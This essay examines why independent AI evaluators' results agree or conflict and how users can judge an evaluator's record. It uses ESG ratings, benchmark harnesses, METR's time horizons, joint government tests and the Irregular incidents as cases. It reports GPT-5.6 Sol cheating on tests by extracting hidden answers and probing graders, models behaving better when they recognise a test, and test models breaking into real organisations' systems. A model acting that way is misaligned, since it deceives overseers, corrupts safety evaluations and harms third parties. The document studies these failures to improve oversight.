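Public benchmarks save evaluators a lot of work, but a fault in one affects everyone who uses it. In 2025, government institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU jointly tested the hacking abilities of two models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the institutes used a version of the benchmark Cybench built by the American institute CAISI. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so they may have looked less capable than they were. Contamination has the opposite effect. If a developer has trained a model on a benchmark's questions, even by accident, every evaluator that uses those questions gets an inflated score.

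Shared suppliers can spread mistakes in the same way. Evaluators often use a language model as a "judge" to mark answers, because human marking is slow. In another part of the 2025 exercise, two judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and for most languages they were more lenient than the annotators. Evaluators that use the same judge model share its leniency, even if they wrote their questions separately.

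Evaluators may also rely on the same limited evidence from the developer. METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. A second evaluator with the same scores would probably agree, and both would be wrong if the scores were misleading. Short deadlines can have a similar effect. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If a dangerous ability takes a month to draw out, they may all miss it.

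The model itself may be the hardest source of shared error to remove. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will skew evaluators' results in the same direction, even if the evaluators have nothing else in common. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

METR noticed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Several clean reports on such a model would be ambiguous for that reason. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot resolve this ambiguity,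 and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Staying close to the consensus

Evaluators can also make the same mistake because they watch one another. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why managers who care about their reputations may ignore their own information and copy other managers. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information, while the others receive only noise. Bad luck can mislead all the able managers at once, so a manager who is wrong alone looks less able than one who is wrong along with everyone else. A manager who decides second therefore has a reason to copy the first.

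Suppose four evaluators have called a system safe, but a fifth evaluator's own tests make it 70% sure that they are mistaken. It would lose 10 units of reputation if it were wrong alone, but only 3 if it were wrong along with the others. If it raises the alarm, it has a 30% chance of being wrong alone, so its expected loss is 3 units. If it agrees with the others, it has a 70% chance of being wrong with them, so its expected loss is 2.1 units. Agreeing is therefore better for its reputation unless it is more than about 77% sure that the others are mistaken. If it agrees, users will see five favourable reports, even though the fifth evaluator thinks the system is probably unsafe.

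Users can reduce herding by giving evaluators credit for lone warnings that prove right. If a correct lone warning earned the evaluator 3 units in this example, it would speak up once it was about 63% sure. But too much credit would encourage evaluators to disagree just to get attention. It is an open question whether the pressure to herd or the pressure to stand out is stronger among AI evaluators.

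Evaluators' results can converge even if nobody is protecting a reputation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate substantial differences. This is sensible because bad configuration can make a model perform worse. However, an evaluator that looks for bugs only when its results differ from published ones will miss the mistakes that make them agree.

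It would help if evaluators recorded their conclusions before seeing anyone else's. The organisers of the 2025 joint exercise did this on a small scale. After feedback from an earlier round, they kept the judge models' verdicts separate from the human annotators' main worksheet so that the annotators would not be influenced by them.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Disagreement has several possible causes, and research on ESG ratings offers a good way to separate them. These ratings grade companies' environmental, social and governance performance for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in one ESG agency's top tenth could be rated below average by another.

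These are correlations between ratings, not between errors, so they should not be used in the formula for the effective number. High agreement could mean that two agencies are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. The disagreement is hard to attribute to companies shopping for favourable ratings, because investors pay the ESG agencies.

Berg and colleagues distinguished three sources of disagreement:

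- Scope: the agencies cover different subjects. One might consider lobbying and another ignore it.
- Measurement: they assess the same subject differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- Weighting: they give the same subjects different importance in the final rating.

To work out each source's contribution, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then compare two agencies using the same weights and only the categories both covered, and attribute the remaining difference to measurement. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weighting for 6%. In an alternative calculation, scope was as important as measurement, but weighting mattered little in both calculations.

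Agencies' measurements differed even on simple facts. The correlation between agencies was only 0.59 on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, which should be easy to establish. Some of the disagreement was systematic, because an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI evaluator with a good general opinion of a developer might similarly interpret unclear results in the developer's favour across many tests.

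Two of the ratings, KLD and MSCI, came from the same company and probably used very similar data. Scope accounted for 81% of the difference between them and measurement for 17%. Shared data can therefore make evaluators agree about what they both measure without making either more accurate.

Rating AI safety is more like rating ESG performance than rating credit. Berg and colleagues note that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and that financial reporting has had a century to mature. AI safety has no single agreed definition, and developers decide much of what they report, so honest evaluators will probably disagree often.

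### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Sometimes one organisation publishes very different results for the same model. Such a gap shows how much method alone can matter, because differences in loyalties or sources of income between evaluators cannot explain it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that an AI system must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games and scoring were the same, but the harness, the software that connects the model to the games, was different.

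In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, but the harness made a large difference at every setting:

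| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In Berg and colleagues' terms, this is almost entirely a disagreement about measurement. Both scores are correct, but the Standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A buyer choosing between developers might start with the Standard score, while someone worried about what Astra could do in capable hands should look at the Provider Adapter score.

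Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the spread of a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. When both models used the Standard harness, the gap was 55 percentage points, not 92. TNW admitted making this mistake in its own launch coverage.

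OpenAI had already complained about the official harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company showed Sol solving all six levels of a game with retained reasoning and compression. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its objection had merit, because a test that discards a model's reasoning may understate what customers will get. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, clearly labelled, which is better than choosing one because users with different questions can each find the result they need.

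### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work.

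METR published three estimates from the same runs:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Evaluators can report different success rates for the same results if they score cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 80% if it counts cheating as success, and 60% (three out of five) if it excludes the tasks on which the model cheated.

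Whether to count cheating as success or failure is a choice about measurement. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated also changes which tasks the result covers, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining tasks would give a fair picture only if the model cheated as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, which is doubtful.

The low estimate is the most relevant to a customer who wants work done as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, though, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The high estimate counts finding a shortcut as doing the work. The cheating itself also matters to anyone deciding whether to give the model access to valuable systems.

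METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tests include few very long tasks, and according to The Decoder only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. If three organisations had each published one of these figures, readers might well have suspected the first organisation of alarmism about cheating or the third of promoting OpenAI. By publishing all three, METR showed that the result depended on one scoring decision.

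### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tested the same models together to learn how much such choices matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It held its first joint exercise in November 2024. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools.

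Half of the third exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran two models through the tasks in nine languages, and the other institutes checked the translations and judged the results. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%, but these figures depended on human annotators, who sometimes disagreed. They could reasonably differ, for example, over whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess.

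The other half consisted of hacking tests. The British, Australian and EU institutes began with the same settings for both models (labelled E and F), including ten attempts at each task, and each institute then varied some of the settings. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark affected success the most, with both models doing far worse on Cybench than on InterCode. Changing the instructions or removing single tools made no significant difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes.

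The results also depended heavily on chance. On about half of the InterCode tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other), each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two evaluators that each allowed only one attempt could easily have reported different results without either making a mistake.

The exercise was meant to improve methods, not to rank models or institutes. The three institutes agreed on benchmarks and starting settings in advance, so the exercise is weak evidence of how much their results would differ if each designed its own test. The differences would probably be larger. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model to testing whole systems and groups of agents.

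NAAIMES has since agreed its first guidance on best practice, which should make evaluations easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring when they compare models. It allows them to vary prompts and settings if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

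If every evaluator adopts the same tests, their reports will agree more often, but their errors will also become more correlated. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because standardisation would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. AI evaluators could avoid much of these problems by standardising how they describe and score results while continuing to design different tests.

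### Reading two reports that conflict

Some conflicts are simple mistakes. Seah and colleagues write that Model E performed worse when the institutes raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and that Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's online summary of the same exercise reverses the two models. The summary probably swapped the labels, because the full report repeats the finding in two separate analyses and suggests a cause in the models' other settings.

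If neither report contains an error, a reader should check whether the evaluators tested the same version of the model and measured the same thing. One evaluator might send a model 500 plain requests for attack software and find that it complies with ten, or 2%. Another might have specialists spend two weeks rewording 100 requests until the model complies with 40 of them. Both results can be right, because the first estimates how often a casual user will get attack software and the second how often a determined attacker could, so their average of 21% would not estimate either rate.

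Even when the questions match, two evaluators' scores may differ by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 50 tasks and two evaluators each run the test once, their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more over a third of the time. Confidence intervals account for this random variation, but not for a flaw that affects every run.

A well-documented finding that a model can do something dangerous usually deserves more weight than a report that it can't, because the second evaluator may not have tried the method that worked. The finding doesn't deserve that extra weight if it came from a faulty test or a shortcut, as METR's longest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol partly did.

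Evaluators can disagree honestly because their methods differ, and users who start by asking which one is biased will often miss this. Payment and other ties are a more plausible explanation when two evaluators used similar methods on the same version of a model and still disagree by more than chance would explain, particularly if the favourable report came from the one with more to lose. The two evaluators can often settle the matter by each running the other's method on the same version. If both then get the same pair of results, the difference in method caused the disagreement.

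### When a composite score hides the conflict

A composite score, such as Artificial Analysis's index, works well when the results it combines are separate estimates of the same thing, because random errors partly cancel out. Berg and colleagues found some sign of this in ESG ratings. The average correlation between agencies' scores was 0.36 for companies' handling of water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for their overall environmental scores.

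Averaging can also hide disagreements that users need to know about. The average of ARC Prize's two headline scores for Astra is 81.3%, which the model did not score under either harness. A user who saw only the average would not learn that the model's performance depends heavily on the tools around it.

Composite scores are especially risky for safety, because a strength in one area doesn't make up for a dangerous weakness in another. A model that scores 70 out of 100 on each of its safeguards against hacking, biological weapons and deception has the same average as one that scores 95, 95 and 20. An insurer covering many small, unrelated losses might reasonably treat the two models alike, but a government worried about one catastrophic failure should not. Publishers can prevent most of this confusion by printing the lowest component score beside the average, along with the range of results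 where evaluators disagree.

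## How users can judge an evaluator's record

Running two evaluators' methods on the same system may explain why their reports differ, but most users can't arrange that. They can more easily ask how often each evaluator has been right before. Weather forecasters build a useful record within months because they make a prediction every day and everyone sees the weather. An evaluator of frontier AI might pass six systems in a year, and most of them would run without a disaster even if the evaluator had not tested them.

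### What a clean record is worth

A clean record builds confidence slowly, even if evaluators differ more than in the earlier example. Suppose that 2% of the systems a careful evaluator passes later fail seriously, compared with 10% for a careless one. Each passed system that doesn't fail multiplies the odds that the evaluator is careful by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Ten such systems multiply the odds by about 2.3, which would raise a user's confidence from 50% to 70%. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 36 systems, or six years at six systems a year, and users would still have to wait to see whether the most recent systems fail later.

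Insisting on a spotless record would also be unfair to good evaluators. A careful evaluator has only a 48% chance of getting through 36 passes without a failure. A single failure divides the odds that an evaluator is careful by five, and the evaluator then needs 19 clean passes to restore those odds.

These calculations assume that users hear of every failure and know whether the evaluator should have foreseen it. If they hear of only half the failures, reaching 20 to 1 takes 73 passes without a known failure. If instead a further 5% of systems fail for reasons no evaluator could have foreseen, and users can't tell these failures from the others, the careful evaluator seems to have a failure rate of about 7% and the careless one about 15%. A failure then only roughly halves the odds that an evaluator is careful.

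An evaluator's record also depends on its clients. One that works only for the most cautious developer may have fewer failures among the systems it passes than a stricter one that takes on reckless developers. An evaluator that passes nothing will have no such failures, so users also need to know about its false alarms.

An evaluator's staff and methods may have changed by the time its record is long enough to be useful. If a quarter of the staff leave every year, only about 18% of the original team will remain after six years. AI systems change even faster, so a good record of testing chatbots in 2023 is weak evidence that an evaluator can test agents that work unsupervised for days.

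### Replication, back-checks and planted faults

Some tests of an evaluator give results within weeks, so users don't have to wait for accidents. One is replication, in which a second team repeats an evaluation from its published description. If the results are very different, one of the teams has made a mistake or the description left out something important.

Reanalysing the original data takes less work than a full replication. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can redo METR's calculations without access to any model. An online critique, *How to game the METR plot*, used METR's description of its tasks to point out that only 14 of them would take a person between one and four hours, the range in which leading models had improved during 2025. The criticism is fair, and nobody could have made it if METR had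 kept those details private. But reanalysis can't reveal most mistakes in the data, and even a full replication will repeat a flaw in the design if the second team uses the same tasks.

Back-checks like those in Gujarat show whether an evaluator reported what it found, but not whether it ran the right tests. A back-check can be fairly small. If an evaluator misstates 5% of its results, a back-check of 20 results chosen at random has a 64% chance of including at least one misstated result, and a back-check of 60 has a 95% chance.

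One way to test whether an evaluator can find a danger without being told about it is to hide a known fault in a system and see whether the evaluator notices. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had roughly the access of an ordinary user, did not. A fair test therefore has to give evaluators the access they would have in their real work.

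Testing an evaluator with planted faults is much more informative than waiting for accidents. If a careful evaluator finds 90% of the planted faults and a careless one finds 60%, finding nine out of ten multiplies the odds that an evaluator is careful by about 10. Ten clean passes multiplied the odds by only 2.3. The test should include some systems without a planted fault, since otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting a fault every time.

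The main weakness of planted faults is that they test an evaluator's skill but not its honesty. An evaluator that is lenient with paying clients has no reason to be lenient with a system it knows is a test, so testing honesty would require hiding the fault in what looks like an ordinary job. This requires a developer's help, because outsiders usually can't retrain a frontier model. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, or differ from them in other ways.

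### Scoring an evaluator's forecasts

Evaluators often use words such as "low risk" that no later event can clearly contradict. If they gave probabilities instead, users could score those forecasts against what happened. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a 20% chance that someone will publicly bypass a model's safeguards within 30 days of release. If someone does, the evaluator scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. If nobody does, it scores 0.04.

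If the evaluator believes the chance is 20% and reports 20%, its expected score is 0.16. Reporting 5% to please the developer would worsen its expected score to about 0.18, and reporting 50% to seem tough would worsen it to 0.25. Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward honest forecasts in this way. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, the evaluator would do best by reporting 0%.

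In a post of 20 March, METR (2026) applied the same idea to its own statistics. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the length of a task. In the post, it compared several kinds of curve by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results for those tasks. It scored the predictions on two measures, including squared error. The curve that scored best on both was simpler than the one METR uses, because it had the same steepness for every model.

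Scoring forecasts works poorly for the rare disasters that users worry about most. If the true chance of a disaster is 2%, an evaluator that forecasts 2% will beat one that forecasts 10% by an average of only 0.0064 per forecast. If the disaster happens, the evaluator that said 10% will score better on that forecast. Forecasts of common events, such as whether a second evaluator will reproduce a result, are therefore a better test. All the evaluators would have to answer the same questions, or some would pick easy ones. Even then, an evaluator that forecasts common events well may be bad at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

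### Public corrections

Users can also learn how an evaluator works from the corrections it makes to its own work. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, and that it believed most of the flags were right. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

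That is a bad error rate for problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and anyone who compared models' scores before June was relying on a faulty test. If the recorded answers to a third of the problems were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 67%. Outsiders could hardly have found most of the errors, because Epoch has published only 12 problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to others. But Epoch handled the correction well. It warned readers a month before it had new scores, and it kept the old version online so they could compare the two.

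METR made a smaller correction on 3 March 2026. Its method for fitting the curves included a penalty on steepness, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, which can do most of METR's tasks, a shallower curve put the 50% point at a longer task. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR's confidence intervals often extended to half or double the estimate, so a reader who took them seriously would not have been badly misled. Many readers did not take them seriously, and in January one of the original study's main authors had complained that people overstated the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

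METR then looked for other weaknesses and published what it found. Using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks would cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't. The post's author suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Most of these findings made the newest models look less capable, even though METR is best known for showing how fast time horizons are growing, so METR was not just publishing results that suited it.

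#### Whether users punish corrections

Suppose an evaluator finds a mistake in an old report, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it. If they do, the evaluator will lose 40% of its users, so by keeping quiet it loses 4% on average. A selfish evaluator will announce the mistake if it would lose only 2% of its users by doing so, but not if it would lose 5%. Users who react strongly to every correction will therefore hear about fewer mistakes, and the unannounced ones will continue to mislead them.

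Scientists seem to judge researchers less harshly for errors they report themselves. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found in *The Retraction Penalty* that after a researcher retracted a paper, citations of each of their earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. There was no such loss when the researchers had reported the error themselves. This may be partly because people report honest mistakes more readily than fraud. Scientists are also better able to judge a colleague's mistake than a hospital is to judge an evaluator's.

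Nobody has done a similar study of AI evaluators. METR's correction doesn't seem to have harmed its reputation much, since Anthropic asked METR to review the company's security incidents in July and gave it employee-like access in October. But a 20% change in an uncertain estimate was easy to forgive, and developers may react differently from the public.

Counting corrections is a poor way to compare evaluators. Suppose one evaluator makes ten mistakes in 100 results, and finds and corrects eight. Another makes 20 and corrects two. The first has published four times as many corrections but has only two mistakes left, while the second still has 18. A serious mistake should still lower an evaluator's reputation even if the evaluator admits it, because otherwise it would have little reason to check its work before publishing.

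### Irregular and the escaped tests

The security firm Irregular is a good test of whether a public failure damages an evaluator, because its failure was front-page news for weeks. Developers use Irregular to test how well unreleased models can hack by having them attack simulated companies. In 2026, some of the simulations were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described them as sealed off. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems, in most cases apparently mistaking these for part of the exercise. The attack on Hugging Face was a separate event.

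The companies' explanations overlapped but put the emphasis in different places:

- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.
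- OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test and a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.
- Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed one part of the problem to "human oversight". The firm had given an invented company a name that matched a real web address. Irregular said that all the developers' disclosures had the same underlying cause.
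- Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo did not accept all the blame. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, he said that one of the Anthropic incidents resulted partly from instructions that Anthropic had given its model and that Irregular could not see.
- In November the chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, as Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations.

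Anthropic's view of the models also became less favourable. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its own pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. A user who had blamed Irregular alone in July would have had to reconsider.

Even clients with complete records of the tests were slow to notice the problem. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company found it only in July, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs had reached real organisations' systems. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but they disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last, in September. Readers at first had reason to think that several developers had independently lost control of their models, which Constantin points out is a different kind of problem from one badly configured supplier.

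Irregular's own report gave outsiders little to check. It referred to "a handful" of cases without giving a total and did not say when the incidents happened. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* contrasted Irregular's report with UK AISI's report on unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests, which named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times when staff detected them and promised an independent review.

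#### What the failure cost Irregular

According to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), the firm was still negotiating a new investment in September, and the publicity had created a buzz around it. Nevo said Irregular had lost no clients, had grown to 50 employees and had gained Google and OpenAI as clients over the past year. Gaining those two clients does not show that the firm won business after the scandal, because Google's incident happened during an Irregular test in May. Nevo also had reason to sound confident while his company was raising money.

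Irregular also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. The firm does not say when it ran the tests, so OpenAI may have commissioned them before anyone knew about the escapes.

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It later resumed testing and planned new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The pause affected Irregular, but it also applied to other evaluators, so it may have hurt more careful ones too.

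Reputation may still matter. Irregular failed to contain the models, but a client could reasonably think that its measurements of their abilities were still accurate. Developers also had few alternatives for this kind of work, and investors were keen on AI security in general. The case suggests, though, that an evaluator's commercial survival depends much more on the developers that hire it than on the public. The people whose systems the models attacked had never been Irregular's clients, so they had no business to take away.

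### Who does the checking

Most users will not investigate an evaluator themselves, even when doing so would be well worth the cost, and the chance that nobody investigates rises with the number of users. Suppose checking an evaluator's record costs $20,000 and each user gains $40,000 from the result, whoever pays for it. A single user would pay. If there are two users and each hopes the other will pay, the stable outcome is that each checks half the time, which leaves a 25% chance that nobody does. That chance rises to 46% with ten users and about 50% with 1,000, even though 1,000 users would together gain $40 million from the check.

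In practice, users rely on the few insurers, independent experts and journalists who have their own reasons to check an evaluator's work. An insurer with many customers who use the same model would bear a large share of the losses from a bad evaluation, so it may find the $20,000 worth paying, but it has no reason to share what it learns with competitors. Independent experts can explain what is missing from a report, as Woodward did, but they can rarely obtain the missing information. Journalists publish what they find. TNW reported in August that one supplier was behind the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents, weeks before Irregular publicly confirmed the link to all four developers. But statistical flaws in an evaluation, such as confidence intervals that are too narrow, will attract fewer readers than a model breaking into a company.

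#### Models of discerning users and the media

Several researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study what happens when users pay attention to the quality of oversight. In these models, successful strategies spread because players tend to copy whatever has earned others the most, rather than working out the best strategy in advance.

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi and colleagues (2024) modelled users, developers and regulators. Users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or stay away and gain nothing. Developers can make a safe system or a cheaper, unsafe one, and regulators can do their job well or badly. In the model, safe development and user trust emerge only if regulators have an incentive to regulate effectively.

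In one model, regulators can have two incentives to do good work. The first is a direct reward, which leads to some safe development and some trust, provided the AI system is not too risky for users. The second comes from users who trust AI systems only when the regulators are effective. Regulators in the model benefit when more people use AI, so they lose out when users refuse to trust a bad regulator. This makes regulators effective and developers safe, as long as regulation doesn't cost too much.

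The result would apply to private evaluators only if they too lost income when users stopped trusting them. The model also assumes that users know how good the regulators are, whereas users don't know how good AI evaluators are. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which puts language models in the players' roles, also assumes that regulators' reputations are public before the game begins.

Balabanova and colleagues (2025) relaxed this assumption in *Media and Responsible AI Governance* by adding commentators, who can investigate developers or regulators and advise users whether to trust them. They found that the media can act as a "soft" regulator, even where no official regulation exists, because unsafe developers lose users when they get bad publicity. This works only if good investigations are cheap enough, or pay well enough, for commentators to do them. Otherwise users follow unresearched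 advice.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) examines how the difficulty of checking affects trust, which it treats as a habit of checking less often in a repeated game between users and developers. When checking is hard, users do less of it and developers can shift more and more of the risk onto them. Easier checking encourages developers to be trustworthy and helps users trust them the right amount. None of these models uses data on real users or evaluators, so they can't show how much easier checking would have to become. They do give evaluators' critics the practical aim of making reports easier to check rather than asking every user to be more suspicious.

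### What reports have to publish

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) in a series by members of NAAIMES, proposes a minimum for every evaluation report. Each report should state the test's purpose and the kind of use it is meant to represent, the method, the exact version and settings of the system, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

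The Canadian advice illustrates why uncertainty matters with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The advice also recommends withholding some information, such as questions about weapons, ways around a model's safeguards, and enough of the test questions to prevent developers from training on them. Evaluators can describe how they built and checked a secret set of questions without revealing the questions, and can show more to governments than to the public.

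These requirements help a user to read one report. To judge an evaluator over several years, users also need a record that includes:

- every conclusion that the evaluator has published, with the date and, where possible, a probability that later events can test;
- the number of systems it has assessed, passed and failed;
- every correction, with the old version still available;
- the people who led each evaluation, so that users can see whether they are still there;
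- a note of the test set-up behind each result.

The number of systems matters because an evaluator that has passed only a few can easily look better than it is. Even a careless evaluator, with a failure rate of 10%, has a 43% chance of passing eight systems without a failure. A user who looks only at failures would prefer an evaluator with none among eight systems to one with two among 40, even though the first has almost no record.

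Evaluators who keep notes on how they set up a test can correct old results. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary prompted by the Irregular affair, describes an evaluator discovering three months later that it had set up a test wrongly. The evaluator should be able to tell each client whether the fault affected its results. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to document each change they make to a test while running it, the reason for the change and its effect on the results.

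Some evaluators can't publish a full record because their contracts forbid them to name a client or a system. They could still publish yearly totals and deposit sealed forecasts with a third party, to be opened when the developer releases the system. Without an official inspector, users would have to take the totals on trust, but they could check the forecasts as soon as they were opened.

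## Accreditation, licensing and legal duties

An official inspector could check the records and contracts that evaluators cannot publish. Governments can also set a minimum standard for evaluators, or oblige developers to hire one. Official measures of this kind tell users different things:

- Registration puts an evaluator on a public list with some facts about it. A user learns who the evaluator is and where to complain, but nobody has necessarily judged its work.
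- Accreditation is formal confirmation by a recognised body that an evaluator is competent and meets set rules. An evaluator without it can often still work.
- Licensing makes the work illegal without the state's permission. A user learns that the evaluator met the conditions for a licence and has not lost it.
- A mandatory audit is a duty on the developer. A user learns that an audit took place, but not how good it was.

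Accreditation can give users information sooner than a track record can. Suppose half of all evaluators are careful, and an accrediting body approves 95% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. A user who knows nothing else should be 76% confident that an accredited evaluator is careful. In the earlier example, ten clean passes raised that confidence only to 70%. But like a track record, accreditation goes out of date as staff and methods change.

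Official oversight can also give an evaluator more reason to be honest. Inspections raise the chance that someone discovers a lenient report, and losing a licence can end the business even if clients would have stayed. But if every evaluator has the same certificate, users may stop comparing them, and an evaluator gains little by exceeding the minimum standard. If the law requires developers to buy evaluations, an evaluator can also keep its clients after users have stopped trusting its reports.

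### The regulatory licence

The law professor Frank Partnoy made a similar argument about credit ratings in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). Besides the bank rules described earlier, American rules allowed some investors to hold only bonds rated highly enough by a recognised agency. A borrower with a high rating could therefore sell to more investors, and would pay for the rating even if nobody learned anything from it. Partnoy called this permission a "regulatory license" and argued that agencies could prosper by selling it whether or not their ratings were accurate.

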